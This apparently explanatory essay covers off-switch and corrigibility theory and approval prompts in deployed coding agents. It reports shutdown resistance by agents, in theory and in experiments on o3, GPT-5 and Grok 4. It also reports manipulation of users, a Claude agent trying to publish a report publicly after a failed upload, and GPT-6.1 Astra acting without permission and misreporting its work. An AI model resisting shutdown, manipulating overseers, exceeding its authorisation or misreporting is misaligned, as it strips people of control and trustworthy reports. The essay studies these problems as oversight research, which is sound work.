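In the basic example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action therefore either earns 2 or loses 50. Only the human knows θ. She recommends an action, and the agent decides whether to follow her advice. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign in the agent's formula to a plus.

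The faulty agent believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Since both are more than the safe action's value of 1, it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In its model, nobody with either preference would choose the safe action on purpose, so it treats her advice to choose it as a mistake.

Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average payoff is −1.05, compared with 1.5 for an agent that never has the fault. The pair earns 2 in the half of cases where θ is 0, earns 1 in the 45% where θ is 1 and the agent works properly, and loses 50 in the remaining 5%. If the probability of the fault is above about 6%, she would do better not to use the agent.

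Carey then lets the human order a shutdown after the agent has started on the risky path but before the loss occurs. The faulty agent ignores the order because it still expects to gain by continuing. The theorem about the off-switch game doesn't apply, since it requires the agent to draw correct conclusions about the human's preferences from what it observes.

Hard-coding the agent to obey a shutdown order solves the problem in this example. The human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. A faulty agent would still prefer to continue, but it has to obey. The human then gets 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

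The loss returns if the agent can avoid the situation in which the shutdown order takes effect. Carey considers two ways of changing the agent's payoff to prevent this:

1. **A large reward for shutting down.** The agent no longer avoids the button, but now it shuts down even when it is working properly, so the human gets nothing.
2. **Compensation equal to what the agent would otherwise have expected to earn.** This is a simple version of an idea called utility indifference. It works if avoiding the button costs the agent a little. It fails if avoiding the button earns the agent a little, for instance because it can use the button's hardware for something else.

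Carey notes that a wrong prior, discount rate or model of the world could cause the same kind of trouble as a sign error. One earlier safeguard had the agent obey for a trial period and then check how well its model predicted the human's instructions. If the model did badly, the agent would obey her from then on. But if the agent can't tell a good action from a bad one and treats them as the same, it will predict her choices perfectly and pass the test. It will then perform the bad action every time, which means it will never shut down if shutting down is the good action.

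An agent can even have the right payoffs and still misread the human, as in the block-building example. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the inference ceiling appears whenever every action that suits one goal also suits another. With two possible goals, suppose k actions suit the first and m actions, including those k, suit the second. If the agent starts with probability b for the first goal, then after seeing one of the shared actions it can't become more confident than

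bm / (bm + (1 − b)k)

In the block example, k was 1 and m was 2, which gives the earlier formula, 2b/(1 + b).

### Replies to Carey's criticism

Carey's argument concerns how much has to be right for a shutdown button to work. The button is meant for cases in which the other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on a correct prior, a correct payoff formula and a correct list of actions all at once. One reply is that any safety method, including a hard-coded shutdown, can fail if someone implements it badly, but this does not address how many things have to be right.

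The faulty agent ignores the human because it has no doubt about its formula. Suppose it instead gave a 1% probability to the correct formula, which has the minus sign, and that the human accidentally recommends the wrong action 0.5% of the time. Before she says anything, the probability that the risky action would lose 50 is 0.5%. If she recommends the safe action, that probability rises to 50%. The agent then expects the risky action to lose about 11, so it follows her advice, even though it started out 99% sure of the wrong formula.

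This suggests that the examples count more against leaving the truth out of the agent's hypotheses than against basing deference on uncertainty. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) summarises the result similarly, as a risk that arises when a designer doesn't appropriately specify the agent's uncertainty about the payoff.

Carey accepts that the earlier theorems hold if the model has no errors, but doubts that anyone could build such a model. The agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Reasoning over all possible worlds and preferences is intractable, so designers would have to use approximations, which could introduce new errors. Being unsure whether a plus sign is correct also wouldn't help an agent that can't distinguish shutting down from carrying on.

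Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could verify separately. The module should be able to override the rest of the system. The agent should have no incentive to damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the assistance game but does not construct one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes such a design, replacing the single payoff with five separate parts that cover deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower-priority part can make up for a loss on a higher one, and the task reward is bounded. For example, if ignoring a shutdown order loses 10 points and the task can earn at most 1, an agent with Carey's sign error might still be wrong about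 the task, but it could no longer expect to gain 54 by carrying on. The part that protects access to the switch should also stop the agent from avoiding the button for a small benefit.

Nayebi proves guarantees for the partially observable off-switch game and for multi-step tasks. The guarantees allow for small errors in how the agent learns each part and in how it plans, but a reversed sign in the deference part would not be a small error. The design makes mistakes in specifying the task less dangerous, but the designer still has to specify deference correctly.

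## Checking whether a proposed policy keeps the human in control

Nayebi proves with two very small examples that neither a good average payoff for the human nor her ability to stop the agent guarantees the other. In the first, the agent asks before acting, tells the truth and obeys the reply, but the human says "yes" to everything. She gets −2 from the action, when switching the agent off would have given her −1. In the second, the action is always slightly good for her, and the agent disables the off switch and acts without communicating with her. She gains, but she could not have stopped the agent if the action had been harmful.

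A designer therefore has to check control separately, and *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives definitions for this. In its model, the agent makes a first move, which may affect what the human sees or asks for. She then asks it to stop (H = 0) or lets it continue (H = 1). The agent moves again, and it either shuts down (S = 0) or keeps going. U is her payoff, where 0 is neutral. The model separates the request from the shutdown because an agent may be unable to stop, for instance if it has handed its work to other programs that keep running.

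### Obeying a request to stop

An agent is *obedient* if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The "do" means that we set the request to "stop", even in situations where the human would never have made it, and check whether the agent shuts down. A weaker test covers only the situations where she would actually ask it to stop. An agent that passes only the weaker test may ignore her the first time she does something unexpected.

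Obedience protects her only if she asks at the right moments. Carey and Everitt call her *vigilant* if she asks the agent to stop whenever its policy would otherwise leave her worse off than a shutdown, judging by her observations o:

E[U | o] < E[U with S = 0 | o] ⟹ H = 0

A vigilant user may stop the agent when she doesn't need to, so a user who knows nothing can be vigilant by refusing everything. Carey and Everitt note that knowing more about the agent's future policy lets her be vigilant with fewer refusals. This is a good reason for an agent to announce its whole contingent policy instead of only its next step.

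An agent that obeys the human can still manipulate her. Carey and Everitt give an example for utility indifference, the method that compensates an agent for being shut down. The agent does whatever the human asks, but it first manipulates her so that she sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown she wants. Her average payoff is −1/4, so she would do better without the agent.

An agent can also make itself indispensable, like the travel agent that cancelled a ticket before asking about a replacement. To rule this out, Carey and Everitt require the agent to be *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down would leave the human with an average payoff of at least 0. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant.

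Such an agent never gives the human an average payoff below 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, she asks the agent to stop and it does. Her average payoff is therefore at least what she would get by always shutting it down, which is 0 or more because the agent is cautious.

### Stopping without a request

Few people can supervise an agent constantly. An agent is *shutdown aligned* if it stops whenever stopping would be better for her, whether or not she asks:

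E[U | o] < E[U with S = 0 | o] ⟹ P(S = 0 | o) = 1

This demands nothing of her, but she has to rely on the agent to work out what she wants.

Carey and Everitt illustrate the difference with a chatbot. Suppose half of its users enjoy talking to it, which is worth 1 to them, and the other half would rather stop, so that continuing is worth −1. A respectful chatbot does what users ask without influencing their requests, for an average value of 1/2. A devious one manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It also stops exactly when it should, so it is shutdown aligned, but its users are not in control.

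The problem with the devious chatbot is that it violates *non-obstruction*. This condition is defined relative to a list of ways the human's preferences might change, each paired with the accompanying change in her requests. A policy is non-obstructive if, after every change on the list, its average payoff is at least as high as that of shutting down. If a user comes to care only about whether the chatbot obeys her, with a payoff of 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, the devious chatbot earns −1 every time, while shutting it down would earn 0.

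The table compares four policies, with non-obstruction judged over all changes that leave the human as vigilant as before.

| Policy | Obedient | Shutdown aligned | Non-obstructive | Shutdown instructable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her requests alone and obeys them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reverses her requests, then does the opposite | No | Yes | No | No |
| Obeys, but talks her out of stopping it when she should | Yes | No | No | No |
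| Obeys and keeps her vigilant, but has made stopping harmful | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is non-obstructive in this sense exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The human benefits from this only if she notices that her wishes have changed and asks for what she now wants.

They also prove that a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent must sometimes keep the human vigilant and obey the stops she requests. This holds if the agent controls its own shutdown, doesn't shut down every time, and can't rule out that she needs it to stop when she has asked it to or isn't vigilant.

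Carey and Everitt propose telling an agent to maximise its reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. They note that checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true payoff function, and a designer who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it. In practice, the designer needs substitutes, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans or penalising it for side effects.

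### Five objectives in order of priority

Nayebi's design aims to secure obedience without knowing the human's true payoff. For a single round, the five objectives are:

- **Deference, U₁:** 1 if the agent waits for the human's reply, and −1 if it acts or switches itself off without one.
- **Switch access, U₂:** 0 if the agent's move doesn't affect whether the off switch works, and negative if it does.
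- **Truthfulness, U₃:** 1 if every sentence the agent writes is true, and −1 otherwise.
- **Low impact, U₄:** between 0 and −1, depending on how far the agent's move shifts a set of other measures from where they would be if it had done nothing.
- **Task, U₅:** the ordinary payoff, between −B and B.

The agent maximises the weighted total α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where each weight is smaller than the one before. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits for a reply, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has the least possible impact, and only then pursues the task, provided that

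α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

where c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. If B and c are both 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. Acting without asking then earns at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, even if everything else goes perfectly. Waiting earns at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if the agent lies, has the maximum impact and gets the worst task result. So it always waits.

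This argument doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the task, how often the human makes mistakes or what either of them has observed. But in the original off-switch game, an agent that is sure of the human's preferences has no reason to ask. The result is less surprising than it may sound, because the largest weight goes directly to waiting.

Truthfulness gives weaker protection, since an agent that writes nothing receives the maximum score for it. Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can omit crucial information. Among the true, low-impact messages, the agent picks the one that scores highest on the task, given how the human will respond. If the designer has specified the task wrongly, the agent may choose true sentences that lead the human to approve the wrong action. To prove that the human benefits on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human is vigilant and that the agent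 being off is worth at least 0.

### When the agent has to learn its objectives

In practice, an agent would learn approximations of these objectives. Let ε be its planning error plus four times the error in its learned total. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure in one round is at most

ε × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where a failure means acting or switching off without a reply, lying or having an avoidable impact. The Δs are safety margins that depend on the gaps between the weights. For the weights above they are 1, 3 and 1, so an ε of 0.03 limits the probability of failure to 7%. Multiplying all the weights by ten would widen the margins tenfold, but it would also magnify any errors in the learned objectives.

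The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error over all possible histories, which is much harder to establish. A learned measure of truthfulness could be almost perfect on average but badly wrong in one rare conversation, and the agent might seek out that conversation because it scores well.

The guarantee becomes far weaker over many rounds. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Nayebi multiplies the bound by the sum of 1/γᵗ over all rounds t, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.05 and five rounds, the sum is about 168,000. A failure in a late round hardly changes the discounted total, so a tiny error in that total still allows a high probability of failing late.

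The safety margins must also exceed anything the agent could gain in later rounds. According to Nayebi's appendix, this is possible at best for a discount factor γ below 1/3, unless the designer limits the rewards further. But raising the low-impact weight also forces up the three weights above it, and accounting for this lowers the limit to about 1/11. An agent with γ that low would place very little value on anything beyond the current round.

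The one-round theorem is a stronger basis for a design than two other results in that version, which guarantee less than they seem to. One bounds a meter of lost control that runs from 0 to 1, but the bound allows a 96% probability that the meter will pass 0.9 within ten rounds. The other guarantees a net benefit to the human if the worst average task payoff is at least B, but B is also the highest possible payoff, so the condition holds only when even the worst average equals the maximum.

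### Agents that someone has modified

Nayebi would hard-wire the five objectives and make every copy of the agent inherit them, but an attacker could overwrite them. Nayebi proves that no program can always determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever break the rules. We can take any computer program and build an agent that runs it, then disables its own off switch if the program finishes. A checker that worked on every agent could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general.

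The proof doesn't apply when the agent runs for a fixed number of steps, because a tester can simulate those steps repeatedly and count the failures. Nayebi's procedure passes an agent if the estimated failure rate is below a quarter, so an agent that broke the rules in a tenth of runs would usually pass. Ruling out rarer failures requires more testing. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

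Repeating behavioural tests also doesn't establish whether an agent will keep learning from corrections. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a policy can remain compliant while the learning system behind it becomes less able to absorb future corrections. Such an agent could obey every "stop" today but not learn from being stopped.

### Five questions for a finite policy

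A contingent policy with a short list of replies is much easier to inspect than an arbitrary program. Suppose an agent proposes the following policy to a clinic's manager for moving the clinic's appointment records to a new system.

| Manager's reply | Agent's action |
|---|---|
| "Now" | Move the records and delete the old database |
| "Tonight" | Do the same at midnight |
| "Stop" | Halt, unless the agent judges that halting would damage the records |
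| No reply for ten minutes | Treat it as "now" |

The definitions suggest five questions, in an order that puts the most basic requirements first.

1. **Is there a reply that stops the agent?** "Stop" is on the list, but it also has to cancel anything the agent has already started. If the manager says "tonight" and changes her mind at 11 pm, "stop" must cancel the midnight job. The policy should also say what halting involves. Carey and Everitt point out that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. Here, the agent could finish copying the current record and then halt.

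2. **Does it work whatever the agent believes?** It doesn't, because the agent will carry on if it wrongly concludes that halting would damage the records. The fixed procedure for halting makes this exception unnecessary, so the designer can delete it.

3. **Can the agent act before any reply?** It can, if the manager is away from her desk for ten minutes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work on agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. Silence should therefore lead to no action. The agent also shouldn't freeze the old system before asking, since "stop" would then leave the clinic unable to take bookings.

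4. **Does each reply change the action as the human expects?** The manager may assume that "tonight" leaves the old database in place until someone has checked the new one. The designer can ask her what she thinks each reply does and compare her answers with the table. Replies that she expects to differ must also lead to different results. In the block-building example, the literal agent completed the tall shape after either reply.

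5. **How much is lost if she errs?** In the notation for menus, the loss from reply h is V_θ(S) − r(h, π(h); θ), the best payoff on the menu minus the one she gets. Suppose the move is worth 4 if the new system can read the records and −100 if it can't. A mistaken "stop" loses 4, while a mistaken "now" loses 100. Keeping the old database for a week might reduce the larger loss to 5.

With this last change, the policy can tolerate many more wrong answers from the manager. Suppose the new system works with probability 0.9, and only the manager knows whether it does. If the agent deletes the old database at once, the clinic does better without the agent when she answers wrongly more than 26% of the time. If the agent keeps the database for a week, that limit rises to 88%.

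An example from Carey and Everitt shows why the agent's beliefs matter so much for the second question. An agent can gain a little by manipulating a person so that her report of what she wants comes out scrambled, and then unscrambling it. She gets slightly more than 2/3 on average if the agent's model of the scrambling is right, but −2/3 if it is wrong. An agent that leaves her alone and does what she says gets her 2/3 either way.

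The designer can't tell from reading the table whether the agent will follow it, so they also have to test the "stop" reply. Thorstad (2026) reviews one such experiment in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4.

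A team at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to let the shutdown happen, so some of the disobedience may have come from unclear instructions. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are more useful for designing such a test than for judging current agents.

### When the best-paying policy fails the check

In the File Deletion game, the agent's half of the optimal policy pair fails the third question. The agent runs legacy code without asking, and the code is legacy half the time, so a forced "stop" works with probability only 1/2. The policy is still cautious, because being off is worth 0, and it benefits the user, who gets 7/4 on average.

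Whether the policy is shutdown aligned depends on what the human can see. If she sees only her version number, the policy earns 1.5 on average with version 1.0 and 2 with version 2.0, so she has no reason to want it stopped in either case. If she also notices that the agent has gone ahead without asking, she can infer that it is running legacy code. Running legacy code with version 2.0 loses 1, so she would want to stop the agent but couldn't.

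The policy is also obstructive. Suppose the user is running a backup, so running any code would lose 10, and she would refuse every request. The agent still runs legacy code half the time, for an average of −5.

### Which should give way

Some researchers would accept less control in return for better results. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a finding by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell that if a person isn't perfectly rational, an agent that acts on her underlying preferences can do better than one that follows her literal instructions. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and that we need to know how serious shutdown resistance is before deciding whether to accept that loss. Carey and Everitt favour human control, but say designers must sometimes restrict it because users can make harmful requests.

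Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the opposite view. He argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the only safe design for a very capable AI is one that defers entirely to its operators and has no preferences of its own about the world. He expects even good values to become distorted as such a system improves itself. But Harms doesn't think obedience is enough. Writing online as Raelifin, he warns that an agent could subtly manipulate people while obeying them. Carey and Everitt require vigilance for the same reason.

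Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims that designers can avoid most of this conflict. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could block any change to its goals without losing any reward, and chooses on that basis without planning further ahead. It then gains nothing by actually blocking a change. Hudson reports that this worked in small grid worlds and with language models given the method in a prompt. These tests don't show how well it would work in agents trained this way for long tasks.

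In the File Deletion game, the choice between asking every time and using the optimal pair depends on how far the designer trusts the payoff table. Asking every time lowers the average payoff by 3/4 of a point. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a situation the table leaves out, like the backup, in which running any code would do serious harm and the user would refuse if asked. The optimal pair still does better on average unless that harm exceeds about 149 points, or about 30 times the largest payoff in the table. A failed clean-up of temporary files would rarely be that bad, but losing a company's only copy of its accounts could be. If the agent can tell the user which code it has, the designer doesn't have to choose between a higher payoff and the user's control.

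## Approval prompts and multiple-choice questions in deployed agents

Agents that write code, browse the web or manage files already present small contingent policies to their users, sometimes dozens of times a day. Most ask the user to approve a single action, approve a plan for the whole task, or pick from a list of answers.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, does all three. By default, it originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Developers who build their own agents on the same software write a function to handle these requests, and Anthropic's *SDK Permissions* requires that function to return either "allow" or "deny". According to Anthropic's 2026 documentation, the function runs either when the agent tries to use a tool that no rule or setting has already approved or when it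 has a question for the user. *通俗版 Claude Code 文档*, an unofficial Chinese guide to the documentation, reproduces a sample question with two answers, each with a line describing its consequences.

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, asks the user to approve a plan before it acts. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Magentic-UI* that the agent lists its steps in plain language, and the user can accept the list, edit it or ask for a new one. If the user doesn't reply, the agent doesn't start.

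The table writes out one request of each kind as a rule over replies.

| Agent's request | User's reply | What the agent does | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May I run this command?" | Allow | Runs the command | What it will do with the result |
| | Deny | Doesn't run it, but may try something else | What else it will try |
| "Here is my plan" | Accept | Starts on the first step | What it will do if a step fails |
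| | Edit | Revises the plan and shows it again | Whether other steps will change |
| | Regenerate | Writes a new plan and shows it | What will be different |
| "How should I format the output?" | Summary | Gives a brief overview of key points | Which points it will leave out |
| | Detailed | Gives a full explanation with examples | How long the explanation will be |

The multiple-choice question comes closest to a full proposal, because the user can read what follows each answer before she picks one.

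### What follows a refusal

Refusing a coding agent's request usually just rules out one command, whereas a refusal in the off-switch game switches the agent off. *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide by the data company Snowflake to its coding agent, explains that the agent sees the denial message and can adjust its approach.

Suppose an agent asks to install a software package. One user refuses because she prefers a different package and wants the agent to try again. Another refuses because nothing new may be installed on that machine, and she wants the agent to stop trying. Both press "deny", so the agent has to guess what each user wants. In the theory, a refusal was worth a fixed 0. Here, its value depends on what the agent tries next, which the user doesn't know when she answers.

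A written reason solves much of this problem. In Snowflake's example, the denial message says that shell commands are not allowed in this session, which rules out the whole category. Magentic-UI's approval requests offered only "approve" and "disapprove", and four of the twelve participants in a study of it by Mozannar and colleagues asked for a third option.

Plans also leave some contingencies uncovered. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs, which could have included a branch for every contingency, but chose a simple sequence of steps because users would find it easier to read and edit. A plan to buy a particular laptop charger therefore doesn't cover what to do if the charger is out of stock. The agent has to ask the user or propose a new plan for approval.

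### How often users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a standing rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow almost any command.

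Experienced users rely more on automatic approval, but they also interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. The figure was over 40% by 750 sessions. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns (the stretches of work between starting and stopping), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

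Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it. They may also give the agent longer jobs, which would leave more time to interrupt each turn.

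Automatic approval also changes the contingent policy, because the agent no longer waits for "allow" and treats the absence of an interruption as permission to continue. This policy protects the user only if she is watching. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so she has little time to notice a mistake, and she is unlikely to sit through the longest turns, which run to more than 45 minutes. One participant in the Magentic-UI study thought that watching the agent the whole time would defeat the purpose of having it.

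Late intervention matters less when the user can undo what the agent did. Only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible in a sample from agents that other developers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude, the model behind these agents, also classified the calls, often without seeing the wider system in which they took place.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users click without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". But the rate alone can't show that users aren't reading, since a perfect reviewer and one who answers at random can have the same rate, as in the subscription example.

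To measure errors directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

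The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user would. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, although they didn't know what the study was measuring. The drop over time fits with fatigue, but people who get through 50 prompts in a session may also click faster from the start. Testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when fatigue could hardly have set in, so shorter sessions alone would not fix the problem.

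The earlier formula for error and cost used one error rate for both kinds of mistake, but here wrong approvals matter far more than wrong refusals. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, that its damage would take 1,000 minutes to repair, that reading a prompt takes 3 seconds, and that the user never refuses a safe command. The time saved per prompt is then as follows.

| Dangerous commands caught | Repair time avoided | Net saving |
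|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 seconds | 57 seconds |
| 13.6% | 8 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 5% | 3 seconds | 0 |

At the rate measured late in a session, the prompts are no longer worth the time it takes to read them. They become worthwhile if the agent asks only about suspicious commands. If one in 50 of those commands is dangerous, a user who catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones avoids an average of 163 seconds of repairs per prompt. The other commands need a different protection because the user no longer sees them.

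Magentic-UI decides when to request approval based partly on whether its developers labeled the type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent always asks before uploading a file and never before scrolling. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. The twelve study participants didn't always agree with these decisions. Six thought that adding an item to a shopping cart was too minor to need approval, but four specifically wanted to approve payments.

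### Replacing the user's reply with a classifier

Anthropic has replaced most of the user's replies with those of a classifier, a program that judges each action before it runs. It made this "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 14, 2026. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. This is also a contingent policy announced in advance.

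The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six it allowed one that the tester had rejected. These results only measure how well it catches dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were justified.

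Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

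### Why people push back on plans

Users of Claude Code refuse only 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. This difference doesn't establish that people review an agent better when they can see more of what it intends to do. Agents may write more bad plans than bad commands, and a user may reject a sound plan because reading it gave her a better idea.

The two requests also call for different knowledge. Whether a plan is good depends largely on what the user wants, which she knows better than the agent does. A shell command often raises a technical question that the agent can answer better, as in the File Deletion game, where the user couldn't tell which code she was approving.

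The Magentic-UI study supports this explanation. Each participant spent an hour with the system, supervising three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Seven edited plans before accepting them, usually to add personal preferences. One found it easier to correct the agent's plan than to write one from scratch. Another admitted being lenient with the plans because they did not yet have a clear idea of what the system could do.

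That last comment suggests a limit to stating the policy. Someone who has never used an agent may understand every line of its plan and still not know which steps the agent will struggle with. Participants learned which ones by trial and error, and several gave the agent requests just to see whether it could handle them.

The study doesn't show how much approving plans improves the results because, unlike the AssistanceZero study, in which people also built houses alone, it had no comparison condition. All twelve participants already had some experience with agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) draws on what appears to be the same study, and adds that the participants worked for a large technology company and that the tasks often triggered the system's requests for human input. The number of requests they saw therefore doesn't indicate how many people would see in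 ordinary use.

Neither this study nor Anthropic's data compares approval of a single action with a full mapping from human replies to agent actions. A direct test would randomly assign people to two groups and show both the same decision. One group would see only "allow" and "deny", and the other would also read what the agent would do after each. The researchers would have to count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately and record how long each decision took.

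### When agents ask questions

Claude Code also stops to ask questions. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Anthropic found that it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reasons for Claude Code's questions and for people's interruptions, as categorized by Claude, were as follows.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
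|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | She had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | She wanted to take the next step herself | 7% |
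| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what she was asking for | 5% |

When the agent stopped, it offered a choice of options about three times as often as it asked for simple approval. In nearly a third of the interruptions, users supplied context or corrections, and a well-timed question might have prevented some of these. But the data don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments or how much its questions helped. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

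Mozannar and colleagues measured a gain, using a language model in place of the user. They ran Magentic-UI on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, calculations and work with files. The simulated user could comment on the plan, help if the agent got stuck, and supply an answer if the agent gave none.

| Simulated user | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
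|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – |
| More capable model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Same model, with notes on how to solve the task | 51.9% | 10% |

In the last row, completion rose by 21.6 percentage points, but the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Even if every request had turned a failure into a success, requests for help would account for only 10 points of the gain. The rest must come from comments on the plan, answers the simulated user supplied, or chance.

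The supplied answers may have contributed a lot, since the user with notes gave the final answer in 18% of tasks and its notes often contained the correct answer. Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time. But few real users have a worked solution, so the experiment could equally overstate what they would add. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer agents may need help with different things.

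The designers told Magentic-UI to ask for help only after its other methods had failed. They note that nobody has a clear record of when to interrupt someone, which makes such a rule hard to tune. Five participants wanted more questions when a request was vague. One wanted to be asked about budget and diet before getting restaurant recommendations. Two preferred to answer several questions at once, which would reduce interruptions but require the agent to anticipate its uncertainties.

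### Whether agents keep to what the user approved

A plan is useful to the user only if the agent follows it. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study found that the agent followed their plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it hadn't incorporated their changes. One of those three felt the agent had a fixed idea of what to do. Ten of the twelve participants changed something while the agent was working, with mixed success.

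An agent that tries to follow its plan may still have to abandon it. On a benchmark of difficult browser puzzles, Magentic-UI replanned in 52.9% of tasks. In normal use, it sends the new plan back to the user for approval, which keeps the user in control but adds another prompt. Three participants complained that they had to approve a change they had just requested.

Agents sometimes go beyond their instructions when their first approach fails. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Claude may have treated this as another way to finish the same task. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. She had agreed to share the report inside the company, and nobody had told her what would happen if the upload failed.

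On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks without human help. In internal tests, it had gone ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and had sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It had also shown more deception than its predecessor, at times failing to report accurately what it had or hadn't done.

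These two faults are worse together. A user can still object after an agent acts without asking, if she finds out. But if the agent's report is also wrong, she may not know there is anything to object to. Reuters gives no failure rates, so it's unclear how often either fault occurred, but OpenAI confirmed the substance of the story. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done.

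Jain also describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", in which a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Asking has a similar drawback, since an agent that checks with the user at every obstacle is hardly more useful than one that gives up. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a syndicated copy of the Wall Street Journal report, adds that OpenAI will concentrate on the safety of future models instead.

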